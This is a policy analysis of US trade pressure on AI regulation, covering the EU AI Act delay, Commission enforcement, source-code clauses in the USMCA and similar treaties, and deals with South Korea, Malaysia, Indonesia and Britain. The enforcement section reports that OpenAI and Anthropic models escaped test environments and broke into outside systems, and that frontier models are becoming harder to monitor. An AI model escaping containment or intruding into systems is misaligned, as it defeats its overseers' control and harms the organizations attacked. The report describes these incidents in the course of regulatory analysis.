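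Vance's speech could not have caused the decision, because the Commission had to draft and approve the program before he spoke. Officials might have been anticipating American complaints, since Trump had attacked the EU's treatment of American technology companies in January. But member governments had already gone more than two years without making much progress on the directive, and some lawmakers considered it unnecessary after the EU extended its product liability law to software in 2024.

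Insiders disagreed about why the Commission withdrew the directive. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, accused the Commission of giving in to industry lobbying. Virkkunen said that the EU was cutting rules to help its own companies, not because of American pressure, but she would probably have said this even if American pressure had been the reason. Still, no known American demand concerned the directive, and lobbying and the deadlock among governments are together enough to explain the withdrawal.

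The case for American influence is stronger for the code of practice, because the US government objected to it. But the draft of March 11, 2025, had already demoted discrimination to an optional risk, the change that most worried the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act. The US mission wrote its letter about six weeks later, so if American pressure caused that change, it must have come through earlier or less formal contacts.

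After the letter, the Commission missed its May 2 deadline for the code and published it ten weeks late, on July 10. The legal duties that the code explains still began on August 2, as planned. The final version still expected developers of the most powerful models to bring in independent evaluators, with limited exceptions. American officials may have influenced some of the wording, as European and American companies did, but outsiders cannot tell who asked for each change.

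### Why many Europeans wanted a delay

The push to simplify EU law began before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, criticized the burden of Europe's technology rules in a report on its weak competitiveness. EU leaders called for action on the report in October, a month before the American election, and in November they asked for a "simplification revolution", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the Council. The Commission has since proposed ten packages of amendments. Most cover subjects such as agriculture, chemicals and defense, so the AI omnibus is part of a much wider program.

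The high-risk duties also depended on unfinished technical standards. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, for example, but a standard has to specify how to measure accuracy. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but the standards were far from ready. The European Union blames the postponement on these missing standards and on delays in setting up national authorities.

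The law would be unlikely to mention pressure from Washington even if lawmakers had given in to it, but outsiders can check the reasons lawmakers did give. Member states had to name their contact points for enforcement by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If the omnibus had failed, the high-risk duties would have taken effect in August 2026 in many countries that were not ready to enforce them.

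European companies asked for much more than they got. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called on the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The heads of Siemens and SAP, Germany's largest software company, wanted the EU to revise the law more fundamentally.

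Member governments also asked for a delay. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and Draghi recommended pausing the high-risk duties in September. On November 18, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany jointly called for a 12-month postponement of the same duties. These requests match the omnibus much better than the American complaints about thresholds and fines. The exemption for machinery also mainly helps European manufacturers, and German machine builders had lobbied for it.

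But the high-risk duties also affect American companies, which sell hiring software and other high-risk systems in Europe. Nagrath describes these duties as the Act's strictest. The US government therefore had reason to welcome the delay, even if Europeans asked for it first.

### How much did American pressure matter?

People who suspect that the Commission gave in to trade pressure can point to the timing. On July 4, 2025, a Commission spokesman answered the companies' letter by saying that there would be no pause and no grace period. The EU and the United States agreed the Turnberry deal three weeks later, and by November the Commission was proposing a delay.

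The best insider evidence also supports this reading. Shortly before the Commission published the omnibus, a senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act and other digital rules. American officials therefore took part in discussions about the changes, but the EU official did not say that Washington had asked for a particular delay or offered anything in return. The Commission may have wanted credit for a change it had already decided to make, which would make the omnibus one of the symbolic concessions that Meyers had recommended.

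The reversal is also less sharp than it looks. In June 2025, before the Turnberry deal, Virkkunen said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards were not ready. The standards were then delayed further, and Draghi, France and Germany called for a delay to the Act. Each would have pushed the Commission towards postponement even without a tariff threat.

The Commission did not postpone its power to fine developers of general-purpose models, even though a delay would have been the obvious concession if it had wanted to please Washington. Most of those developers are American, and European companies had given the Commission political cover by asking for a pause themselves. To use invented percentages, suppose there was a 25% chance that the Commission would keep the date if American pressure was the main cause of the omnibus, and a 75% chance if European causes were.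 Someone who had thought both explanations equally likely should then put the chance that American pressure was the main cause at 25%. The official's remark to the Financial Times should raise that estimate somewhat, and the origins of the simplification program in 2024 should lower it again.

Tariffs could also have contributed to the delay without any bargain over the AI Act. They hurt European exporters, which made governments more anxious to cut other costs for industry. A minister who supported a delay for that reason would have been responding to trade pressure even if no American had mentioned AI. This effect is plausible but very hard to separate from the concerns about competitiveness that Draghi had already raised.

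The evidence supports perhaps 90% confidence that the EU would have postponed the high-risk duties even without American pressure. It is much less clear whether that pressure affected the details of the delay. France and Germany asked for 12 months, and companies got 16 for the uses on the Act's main high-risk list. American pressure might have made the Commission more generous, but there is no public evidence that Washington asked for the extra four months.

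The long delay matters for safety, whoever caused it. It also shows that the political process protected the high-risk duties less well than it protected the text of the Digital Markets Act. The Commission, Parliament and most governments agreed on the change, and the omnibus became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it, with only 57 members of Parliament voting against it. A future American demand for another postponement would meet little resistance if European industry also wanted one.

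### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate developers' AI models and restrict access to the EU market, as well as impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It began in late August by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Because they went to companies on three continents, it is harder for Washington to claim that the Commission is singling out American companies.

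The requests followed a summer of serious incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, 高 reports. But Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to Euronext.

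In October the Commission demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission asked about the incidents, how the companies had changed their practices, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. A regulator that wanted to avoid trouble with Washington could have accepted the voluntary documents.

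By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or wait until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act may limit how far these cases can go, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess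 risks during internal research.

Staffing is another limit. In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 worked in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. People who work with AI developers can help make up for this by reporting violations through a confidential channel that the AI Office has opened.

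Washington does not appear to have threatened tariffs over any of these requests. One reason may be that they have put little burden on the companies so far. Another may be the incidents and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Steptoe reports that after Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, the Trump administration began reconsidering ways to coordinate AI safety with other governments, including vetting new models. If the administration wants to vet models itself, it has less reason to punish Europe for asking about them.

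A large fine would be a harder test of the EU's resistance to trade pressure. Fortune (2026) described the new enforcement team as part of the EU's "tech sovereignty" strategy, which combines regulation with support for European industry. American officials who see the team that way may treat a safety fine on OpenAI much as they treated the competition fines on Google.

If the Commission waits until January to open its investigations, it will be deciding in the same month that USTR holds hearings on the proposed 15% tariff on EU goods. A further delay would not by itself show that trade pressure caused it, because the research exemption gives the Commission a real reason to hesitate. A report that its trade commissioner had intervened, as in the Google advertising case, would be much stronger evidence.

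## Do trade agreements limit inspection of AI systems?

The clearest documented case of trade policy narrowing the AI Act began inside the European Commission, not with a threat from Washington. In April 2021, shortly before the Commission proposed the law, its trade department asked colleagues to bring the draft into line with the EU's new trade agreement with Britain. The draft gave regulators and outside auditors "full" access to the source code (the instructions programmers write) of high-risk AI systems. The trade department wanted to delete the word "full", allow access only to check compliance with the law, and bind anyone who saw the code to confidentiality. According to a Euractiv report quoted in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, the proposal published later that month included all of these changes.

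The effect was small, because the final Act still lets national authorities see the source code of a high-risk system if they give reasons and other checks have proved insufficient. The confidentiality duty probably improved the law. But officials narrowed a safety rule before the public had seen it, and the change did not become public until 2023. Outsiders rarely get to see such papers. In a case before the European Ombudsman, someone had asked for them to find out whether the EU puts trade negotiations ahead of its own lawmaking. The Commission argued that releasing some of them would weaken its position at the WTO and in bilateral trade talks.

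A treaty can restrict safety rules for much longer than a tariff threat can. A parliament can repeal its own law whenever it has the votes, but it can change a treaty only if the other governments agree. Otherwise it has to break the treaty or leave it, and leaving means giving up the treaty's low tariffs. A clause meant for one purpose can therefore limit laws that nobody thought of when it was written.

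### Three versions of the source-code clause

A source-code clause bars governments from requiring access to software source code as a condition of market access. Negotiators introduced these clauses because some governments were making foreign companies hand over their technology in return for permission to do business, according to *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a University of Oxford policy brief (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024).

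One of the earliest versions is Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which Intellectual Property Watch (2015) examined seven years before ChatGPT appeared. The United States left that agreement in 2017, but the remaining countries kept the article word for word in its successor, the CPTPP, which Britain joined in December 2024. The United States, Mexico and Canada wrote a different version into Article 19.16 of the USMCA (Government of Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*). The EU and Britain put theirs in Article 207 of their 2020 agreement, under *Digital Trade*.

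| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 | EU-UK, Article 207 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software covered | Mass-market software, except for critical infrastructure | Any software | Any software |
| Applies only to conditions for import, distribution, sale or use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithms | Not mentioned | Covered if expressed in the source code | Not mentioned |
| Access for regulators | None, though they can require changes to the code | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action | To protect the public safety of users online |
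| Access for courts | Only in patent disputes | For a specific proceeding | Yes |

Public Citizen argues that technology lobbyists narrowed the exceptions when negotiators adapted the Trans-Pacific text for the USMCA, leaving governments less freedom to regulate. For source code, this is only partly right. The USMCA protects more software than the CPTPP and also covers algorithms, but it gives regulators a way to see the code, which the CPTPP does not. The EU-UK clause prohibits the most, because it covers any demand for source code, not just those made as a condition of sale. It also gives safety regulators an exception that is not tied to a particular case.

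All three clauses protect only software owned by a person or company from another member country. The United States belongs to neither the CPTPP nor the EU-UK agreement, and it has no source-code clause with the EU or Britain, so neither of them would breach one by demanding OpenAI's code. Whether the EU could demand Google DeepMind's code is less clear because the company is based in London, and the answer could depend on which Alphabet company owns the software. Canada and Mexico, however, must give American developers this protection.

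### A duty to open every model before release

Suppose Canada passes a law covering AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing such a model, its developer must give government-appointed evaluators access to the model's weights and training code. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and the training code is the software that produces them. An American developer objects, and the US government complains that the law breaches the USMCA.

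The training code is source code, but the clause prohibits demands for access "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of that software". Canadians buy the finished model and the code that runs it. The training code stays on the developer's servers, and the model does not contain it. Canada could argue that it has set no condition for the sale of the training code, because nobody is selling it.

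The United States would answer that the clause exists to stop governments from demanding valuable code in exchange for market access. Under the international rules on interpreting treaties, a panel must consider both the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the agreement. Canada has the better argument on the wording, and the United States has the better argument on the purpose. This dispute would not arise under the EU-UK clause, because it covers source code whether or not anyone sells it.

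The weights are less clearly source code, because no programmer writes them and the file contains billions of numbers rather than instructions. But none of the three agreements defines source code, and Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition either. They also report that people often call machine-learning models "code" because a computer can execute them, and they think a panel could reasonably extend the term to algorithms, training data and related components.

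Specialists in AI oversight usually distinguish source code from model weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats models, data and code as different things for an inspector to check. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) also lists source code and model weights separately. Neither document would bind a USMCA panel, but both are evidence of how people in the field use the terms.

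The developer could instead call the weights an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or obtaining a result. A computer running a model follows such a sequence. It multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the products and repeats this layer by layer. But the clause protects only an algorithm expressed in the source code, which typically contains the general procedure and loads the weights from a separate file. Canada would probably win this point, though the developer could reply that the procedure is useless without the weights.

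If a panel decided that the clause covers either item, Canada would need an exception. One lets a regulator require a company to make code available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Canada could argue that each pre-release test is a specific examination because it concerns one named model. The United States could reply that the duty applies to every large model before anyone suspects a problem. If that counted as specific, a government could call almost any condition of sale an examination, and the clause would prohibit very little.

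The American reading seems stronger here. According to Jones and colleagues, critics of the USMCA's exception read it the same way, and object that it allows access only case by case and leaves no room for checks on products before sale, such as those in the AI Act. The exception also mentions making code available to "the regulatory body", so if Canada hired a private testing company, it would have to show that the company was acting as part of the regulator.

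The same law would fare differently under the other two agreements. If a Japanese developer complained under the CPTPP, Canada could not cite any exception for regulators' access, but it could argue that a model custom-built for one bank isn't mass-market software. The EU-UK exception fits a standing duty better because it lacks the word "specific". Its wording, "the protection of public safety with regard to users online", suits a test for harmful advice to users better than a test for help with biological weapons, because most of the people endangered by such weapons would never have used the model.

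Nobody knows how a panel would rule. A witness told Canadian lawmakers that the USMCA makes regulators' access to code "difficult or potentially impossible" but that nobody had tested the clause, according to openparliament.ca. ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, had found no completed panel report on the USMCA's digital chapter by October 2026 (*USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026)).

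If Canada lost, the United States could withdraw trade benefits until the two sides settled, but Canada would not have to repeal its law. A breach of the clause would also normally require USTR to act under Section 301.

### Access on request

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a particular general-purpose model, whereas the invented Canadian law requires developers to hand over every model before release. The Commission can evaluate a model if it lacks enough information to assess compliance or wants to investigate systemic risks. It then adopts a decision specifying what access the developer must give and by when.

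The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In its comments on a draft of the detailed rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed language extending this access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final rules kept both. Under these rules, the Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and it can make the developer switch off logs that could track the evaluators. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and have proper security. The rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

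A request about one named model, with a stated purpose and confidentiality duties, would fit the USMCA's exception far better than a duty on every developer. The EU does not need that exception to make such requests of American companies, but Canada or Mexico could copy the design.

The drawback is that the regulator has to know where to look. Without a standing duty, it may learn of a dangerous capability only after millions of people have the model. It can reduce this risk by requiring test results and safety documents from every developer and asking for code or weights only when those raise doubts. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order a model off the market or block its release if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

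Even a modest version of this design could conflict with a trade agreement if a panel treated APIs as source code. Jones and colleagues think this interpretation is possible and warn that it would obstruct the simplest form of testing, in which an evaluator only sends questions and reads the answers. They recommend that future agreements define source code narrowly and explicitly exclude APIs.

### When is a safety rule "necessary"?

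A government that breaches a source-code clause can still invoke the agreement's general exceptions. Most agreements base these on Article XIV of the GATS, the WTO's services treaty. It permits measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, to protect human, animal or plant life or health, or to secure compliance with other lawful rules, including safety rules. The public-order ground requires a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The government also must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries or disguises a restriction on trade.

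WTO judges decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They then compare it with less restrictive alternatives the complaining government suggests. An alternative counts only if it is reasonably available and would give the level of protection the defending government has chosen.

In the Canadian case, the United States would probably propose testing through an API instead, which leaves the weights with the developer. Suppose API tests find 60% of dangerous capabilities and tests with access to the weights find 90%. If Canada wants to catch at least 85%, API testing is not an adequate alternative. But if its law sets no goal more specific than "safe AI", a panel could find API testing good enough.

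There is a good technical case for the deeper access. An evaluator who uses an API may see only refusals to dangerous questions. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, and an evaluator needs similar access to find out what it would then do. Jones and colleagues also argue that poor audits can create false trust in a system. However, to make this case, Canada would need evidence about current models, and developers hold most of it.

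Two WTO rulings suggest that a carefully drafted AI safety law could survive a WTO challenge. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos against a Canadian complaint. It held that a government need not quantify a health risk and may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. This would help an AI regulator, because experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that an American ban on online gambling was necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it could not show that the ban applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. An AI testing requirement that exempted a domestic developer could fail for the same reason.

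Some lawyers think the exceptions are narrow. Jones and colleagues quote an analysis by Mitchell, Let and Tang, who advise regulators to demand source code only in "exceptional situations" where an AI system poses a high risk to morals, public order, life or health. Testing whether a system could help someone make biological weapons would meet that standard much more easily than routine audits of hiring software. The general exceptions therefore protect rules meant to prevent catastrophic harm better than other AI rules.

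Canada would have a second defense in such a case. The USMCA lets each government take measures that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, which largely leaves the judgment to that government. The United States has long insisted that other countries cannot second-guess its national security claims, so it would be awkward for it to dispute a Canadian claim that a model able to help design a pathogen is a security matter.

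The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies a similar test to goods. A technical rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfill a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. Legitimate objectives include human health, safety and national security. The agreement covers AI built into a car or a medical device, while access to a model over the internet is more likely a service under the GATS. Governments must also notify other members of many draft rules, consider their comments, and generally base rules on relevant international standards. Inspections and certification must likewise be no stricter than necessary, so a regulator could not demand weeks of testing if a day would give it enough confidence.

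The two agreements put the burden of proof on different governments. Under the GATS exceptions, the government defending its rule must show that the rule is necessary. Under the agreement on technical barriers, the complaining government must show that the rule restricts trade more than necessary. Indonesia failed to show this in the dispute over flavored cigarettes and won only on its discrimination claim.

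### Protection from theft or protection from scrutiny?

Rethink Trade, an American campaign group, made the broadest case against source-code clauses in a July 2023 report. The report's announcement, American Economic Liberties Project's *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden’s Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations* (2023), warns that the clauses would thwart testing before deployment, independent evaluations, impact assessments and ongoing monitoring. This warning is too broad, because a developer can publish an impact assessment, report an incident or let evaluators question its model without revealing source code. Rethink Trade makes a stronger argument when it says that governments need authority to require reviews before deployment, because companies can abandon voluntary promises.

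In a 2021 study, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam reached the narrower conclusion that the EU's own position on source code would limit its ability to regulate AI in consumers' interests, especially if it became part of a WTO agreement (University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021)). The trade department's note from that April supports her. Irion's *Algorithms Off-limits?* describes the clauses as adding to the protection that other laws already give software.

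Cosmina Dorobantu, Florian Ostmann and Christina Hitrova, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wrote a primer on source-code disclosure for trade negotiators. It appears in a book published by CEPR, a network of economists. Dorobantu also helped write the Oxford brief, whose preferred option is to drop the source-code clauses and rely on trade-secret law. Companies can enforce trade secrets themselves in national courts, but normally only a government can enforce a source-code clause.

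Defenders of the clauses worry about governments that demand code to pass it to local competitors. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* describes the aim as protecting American-owned source code from forced disclosure to foreign governments. techUK, a British industry group, tells companies that the clauses let them keep control of their technology. The software industry lobby group BSA proposes a ban on demands for source code as a condition of market access, but acknowledges that authorities may require it in some cases.

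Jones and colleagues found little compelling evidence that the clauses prevent forced disclosure, because the governments known for the practice have not signed them. Defenders can answer that countries that want to join the agreements later would have to accept the clauses. China, for example, applied to join the CPTPP in 2021, and its 2014 rules for suppliers of banking technology had demanded source code.

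Theft is partly a safety concern, because anyone who steals the weights of a powerful model can remove its safeguards. Every copy held by an evaluator is another one that could be stolen. Regulators can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the developer's own computers. That still counts as access under all three clauses, so the treaties make no exception for the inspection methods that best protect against theft.

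Newer trade agreements allow more inspection. *Source Code* (Rosborough, 2025), a report about the right to repair, finds that recent EU texts give regulators wider exceptions than the USMCA does. Britain's agreement with Ukraine lets regulators and designated testing bodies obtain code for an inspection or examination, and does not say that the inspection must be "specific". Its protection for source code explicitly excludes algorithms written in any other form, such as prose, so a regulator can demand a written explanation of how a system works. Britain's agreement with Singapore exempts checks on compliance with codes of conduct and standards.

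Trade agreements differ in how much inspection they allow. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's new agreement with India combines a broad prohibition with narrow exceptions that mostly apply after something has gone wrong, whereas India's agreement with Britain explicitly left room for algorithmic accountability. Tech Policy Press warns that the EU can inspect AI systems under the AI Act, while India, which has no such law, may be unable to adopt one. Although a domestic law does not excuse breaching a treaty, a government that signs an agreement while its partner's inspection law is already in force will find it hard to complain about that law later.

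New Zealand has stopped negotiating source-code clauses. A tribunal that hears Māori claims found that the CPTPP's digital rules did not adequately protect Māori interests, including against biased assumptions in algorithms and training data.

### Washington's reversal and the USMCA review

The United States had promoted these clauses for years. On October 25, 2023, its negotiators in Geneva withdrew support for proposals on data flows, data localization and source code in WTO talks on electronic commerce, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). USTR said that many countries, including the United States, were reconsidering their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space" for those debates. Five days later, President Biden signed the executive order on AI safety tests that President Trump revoked in 2025.

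The decision split Biden's party. Reuters reported that Senator Ron Wyden accused USTR of contradicting the mission Congress had given it, while Senator Elizabeth Warren praised the decision as a rejection of technology lobbyists. Murphy (2023), then a senior official at the US Chamber of Commerce, predicted "swift and painful" effects on American companies and workers. CCIA (2023) called it a retreat from American leadership.

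USTR withdrew only from the WTO proposals, so the USMCA clause stayed in force. The reversal did affect the WTO talks, because the text that most participants settled on in July 2024 contained no source-code clause. In 2026, 67 WTO members agreed on an interim way to bring an e-commerce agreement into effect, ICPA reports.

The second Trump administration has pursued its digital demands mainly through other channels, including the reciprocal trade agreements it has negotiated with individual countries since 2025. In September 2026 USTR asked the public for examples of foreign trade barriers, including "other restrictive technology requirements". A company could use that category to complain about a rule requiring AI inspections. ICPA expects Washington to defend strong source code protection in North America, but this is an inference, because the administration has published no proposal on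 the subject.

The USMCA's first joint review gave the three governments a chance to clarify the clause. On July 1, 2026, the United States declined to extend the agreement in its current form. The agreement remains in force, but the governments will review it every year, and it will expire in 2036 unless they all agree to extend it. In late November, Lowe (2026) wrote in *Notes from Washington (and other trade-related irritations)* that the United States had neither left nor extended the deal while it sought stricter conditions, above all on where companies make their goods.

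AI is a minor subject in these talks. Canada has named digital trade and AI as areas where the agreement may need updating, and in September it finished a public consultation on tracking serious AI incidents and labeling AI-generated content. A law on incident reports could avoid the clause entirely, because the reports need not include source code. Canada suspended its talks with Washington in August, and in October Trump said he was in "no rush" to resume them. Mexico expected another round before the end of 2026 but had no date for it in mid-October. The next formal step is the January 12, 2027 deadline for comments on the 2027 review.

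The three governments could settle the main uncertainties without rewriting the agreement. ICPA suggests they might seek a side letter or joint interpretation that distinguishes source code from model weights. They could use the same document to confirm that a mandatory pre-release test counts as an examination. The US government may come to want this too, because the clause also protects Canadian and Mexican developers in the American market. If Congress passes a law requiring access to the weights and code of every powerful model before release, Canada could raise the same objection on behalf of a Canadian company such as Cohere.

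## Are smaller economies and close allies more exposed?

Governments that depend heavily on the American market have been more willing to accept digital terms from Washington, but not consistently. Malaysia and South Korea, which export a lot to the United States relative to the size of their economies, signed commitments on digital rules in autumn 2025. Indonesia accepted similar terms even though it depends much less on American buyers, while Britain and Brazil conceded little. None of the five repealed an AI safety rule, but only South Korea had a general AI law to repeal.

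### How dependent each country is

The table uses goods trade in 2024, the last year before the new tariffs. The final column shows what the highest general tariff announced in 2025 would have cost in duties if sales had stayed at their 2024 level.

| Country | Share of goods exports going to the US | Those exports as a share of GDP | Highest general tariff announced in 2025 | Duty as a share of GDP |
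| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 19% | 6.8% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Britain | 16% | 2.1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Malaysia | 13% | 10.3% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Brazil | 12% | 1.8% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Indonesia | 10% | 1.9% | 32% | 0.6% |

The usual measure of dependence is the share of a country's exports that go to the United States, but it predicts concessions badly. Britain ranks second on it and Indonesia last. Exports to the United States as a share of GDP are a better predictor, because Malaysia and South Korea then rank well above the others. Canada, which dropped its digital tax within two days of a threat, sells the United States goods worth nearly a fifth of its GDP.

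The figures in the last column are too high, especially for Malaysia and Brazil, because Washington exempted many goods. Even so, Brazil had more to lose than Indonesia and resisted more, probably in part because the two countries faced different demands. Trump tied Brazil's 50% tariff to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva could hardly have called off. Indonesia had no digital services tax in force, so it gave up little by promising not to use one to discriminate.

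### South Korea's promise on platform rules

South Korea accepted its digital terms as part of a much larger bargain. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States set its general tariff on Korean goods at 15% and backed Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. Korea promised $350 billion of investment and committed to ensuring that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies or create "unnecessary barriers" for them. The fact sheet named network usage fees and online platform regulation, but not AI.

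Korea's platform bill has stalled. It would have limited how dominant platforms treat their competitors, much as the Digital Markets Act does. The ruling party postponed it during the tariff talks in summer 2025, and the nominee to head Korea's competition authority said the talks made strict limits on dominant platforms hard to pursue. In a letter to a Brazilian official, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) wrote that the authority's proposals had played "a prominent role" in the negotiations. Both sides connect the bill to the trade talks, which is better evidence of trade linkage than exists for the EU's AI omnibus.

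The pressure continued after the promise. In January 2026 two American investors in Coupang, a US-incorporated online retailer that does most of its business in Korea, asked USTR to open a Section 301 case. They objected to how Korean authorities had treated the company after a leak of data from more than 33 million customer accounts. Investigating a security failure is close to what an AI incident regulator would do. In April Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that some Section 301 actions were "in draft" and that he wanted "outcomes" from Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU*. The Congressional Research Service lists no case on Korea's digital rules among those opened by October.

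Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule, ten weeks after the fact sheet, but the government has chosen to enforce it lightly. It said that during the grace period on fines it would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. When the law took effect, officials also acknowledged that no existing model met the criteria for the extra safety duties.

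Korean companies had their own reasons to want a grace period. In a survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, 98% of AI startups said they were not ready to comply. American companies also benefit from the grace period, and CCIA has criticized the law's threshold, but neither fact shows that Washington obtained the delay. A clearer test will come in January 2027, when the grace period can end and USTR opens its hearings on the excess-capacity tariffs, with Korea among the targets.

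### Malaysia, Indonesia and the reciprocal trade agreements

Malaysia signed an agreement on reciprocal trade with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one on February 19, 2026. In these agreements, the partner opens its market and accepts conditions on its own rules, and the United States limits its tariff in return. Each country was to face a tariff of 19%, with exemptions.

Malaysia agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". It promised not to discriminate against American digital services or make American cloud and social media companies pay 6% of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. It also agreed not to demand source code as a condition of doing business. Indonesia accepted a similar ban on discriminatory digital taxes.

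Malaysia must also consult Washington before it enters a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". This is narrower than a duty to consult before passing an AI law, but it could still matter for safety. Suppose Malaysia and the EU wanted to recognize each other's AI tests, and American developers complained that the tests were too strict. If Washington thought the agreement threatened an essential interest, Malaysia would have to consult it before signing.

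A testing duty that applied equally to every developer would not obviously breach the promise against discrimination. But if only American models exceeded the threshold for testing, the United States could complain of discrimination, as it does about the Digital Markets Act, and this time it could cite a treaty.

The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs the day after Indonesia signed. Neither Indonesia's agreement nor Malaysia's was in force, and both governments had promised concessions in return for relief from a tariff that no longer had a legal basis. Malaysia's trade minister said in March that his country's agreement no longer stood, while Indonesia said it would continue with ratification.

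Washington has since rebuilt much of the leverage. The excess-capacity investigation covered 12 Asian economies, including Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea. *US Section 301 Tariffs on Asia Explained, Up to 35%* (Williams, 2026) reports that 12 of the 14 economies facing the proposed tariffs are in Asia, so all three are among them. The proposed rates run from 15% to 40%. USTR is willing to offer a lower rate to a country that concludes an agreement, as Vietnam and India have already learned.

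Neither country had a binding general AI law when it signed, so there was nothing to repeal. But both acted against an American AI product while their deals were at stake. In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images without consent. Malaysia had signed less than three months earlier, and Indonesia was about to sign. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. Malaysia also continued to draft an AI governance bill, which its digital ministry aimed to finish by mid-2026.

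The Grok bans show that even a dependent government will act when the harm is visible and voters are angry. They are weaker evidence of how such a government would treat tests for dangerous capabilities, which prevent harm that nobody has yet seen.

### Britain's technology deal

Britain had the least to lose from the US tariff announced for it, and Washington pressed it partly by withholding cooperation on technology. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time. The deal is a non-binding memorandum that made cooperation depend on progress with the wider trade deal.

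In December 2025 newspapers reported that the United States had suspended the technology deal. American officials were reportedly frustrated with the trade talks, including Britain's position on food standards and its digital tax. This was unusually direct trade linkage, because the United States withheld cooperation on AI to win concessions on other subjects.

American officials have also criticized Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material, but Britain has kept it. In January 2026, a month after the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the act over sexual images made with Grok. In February, with the deal still on hold, the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

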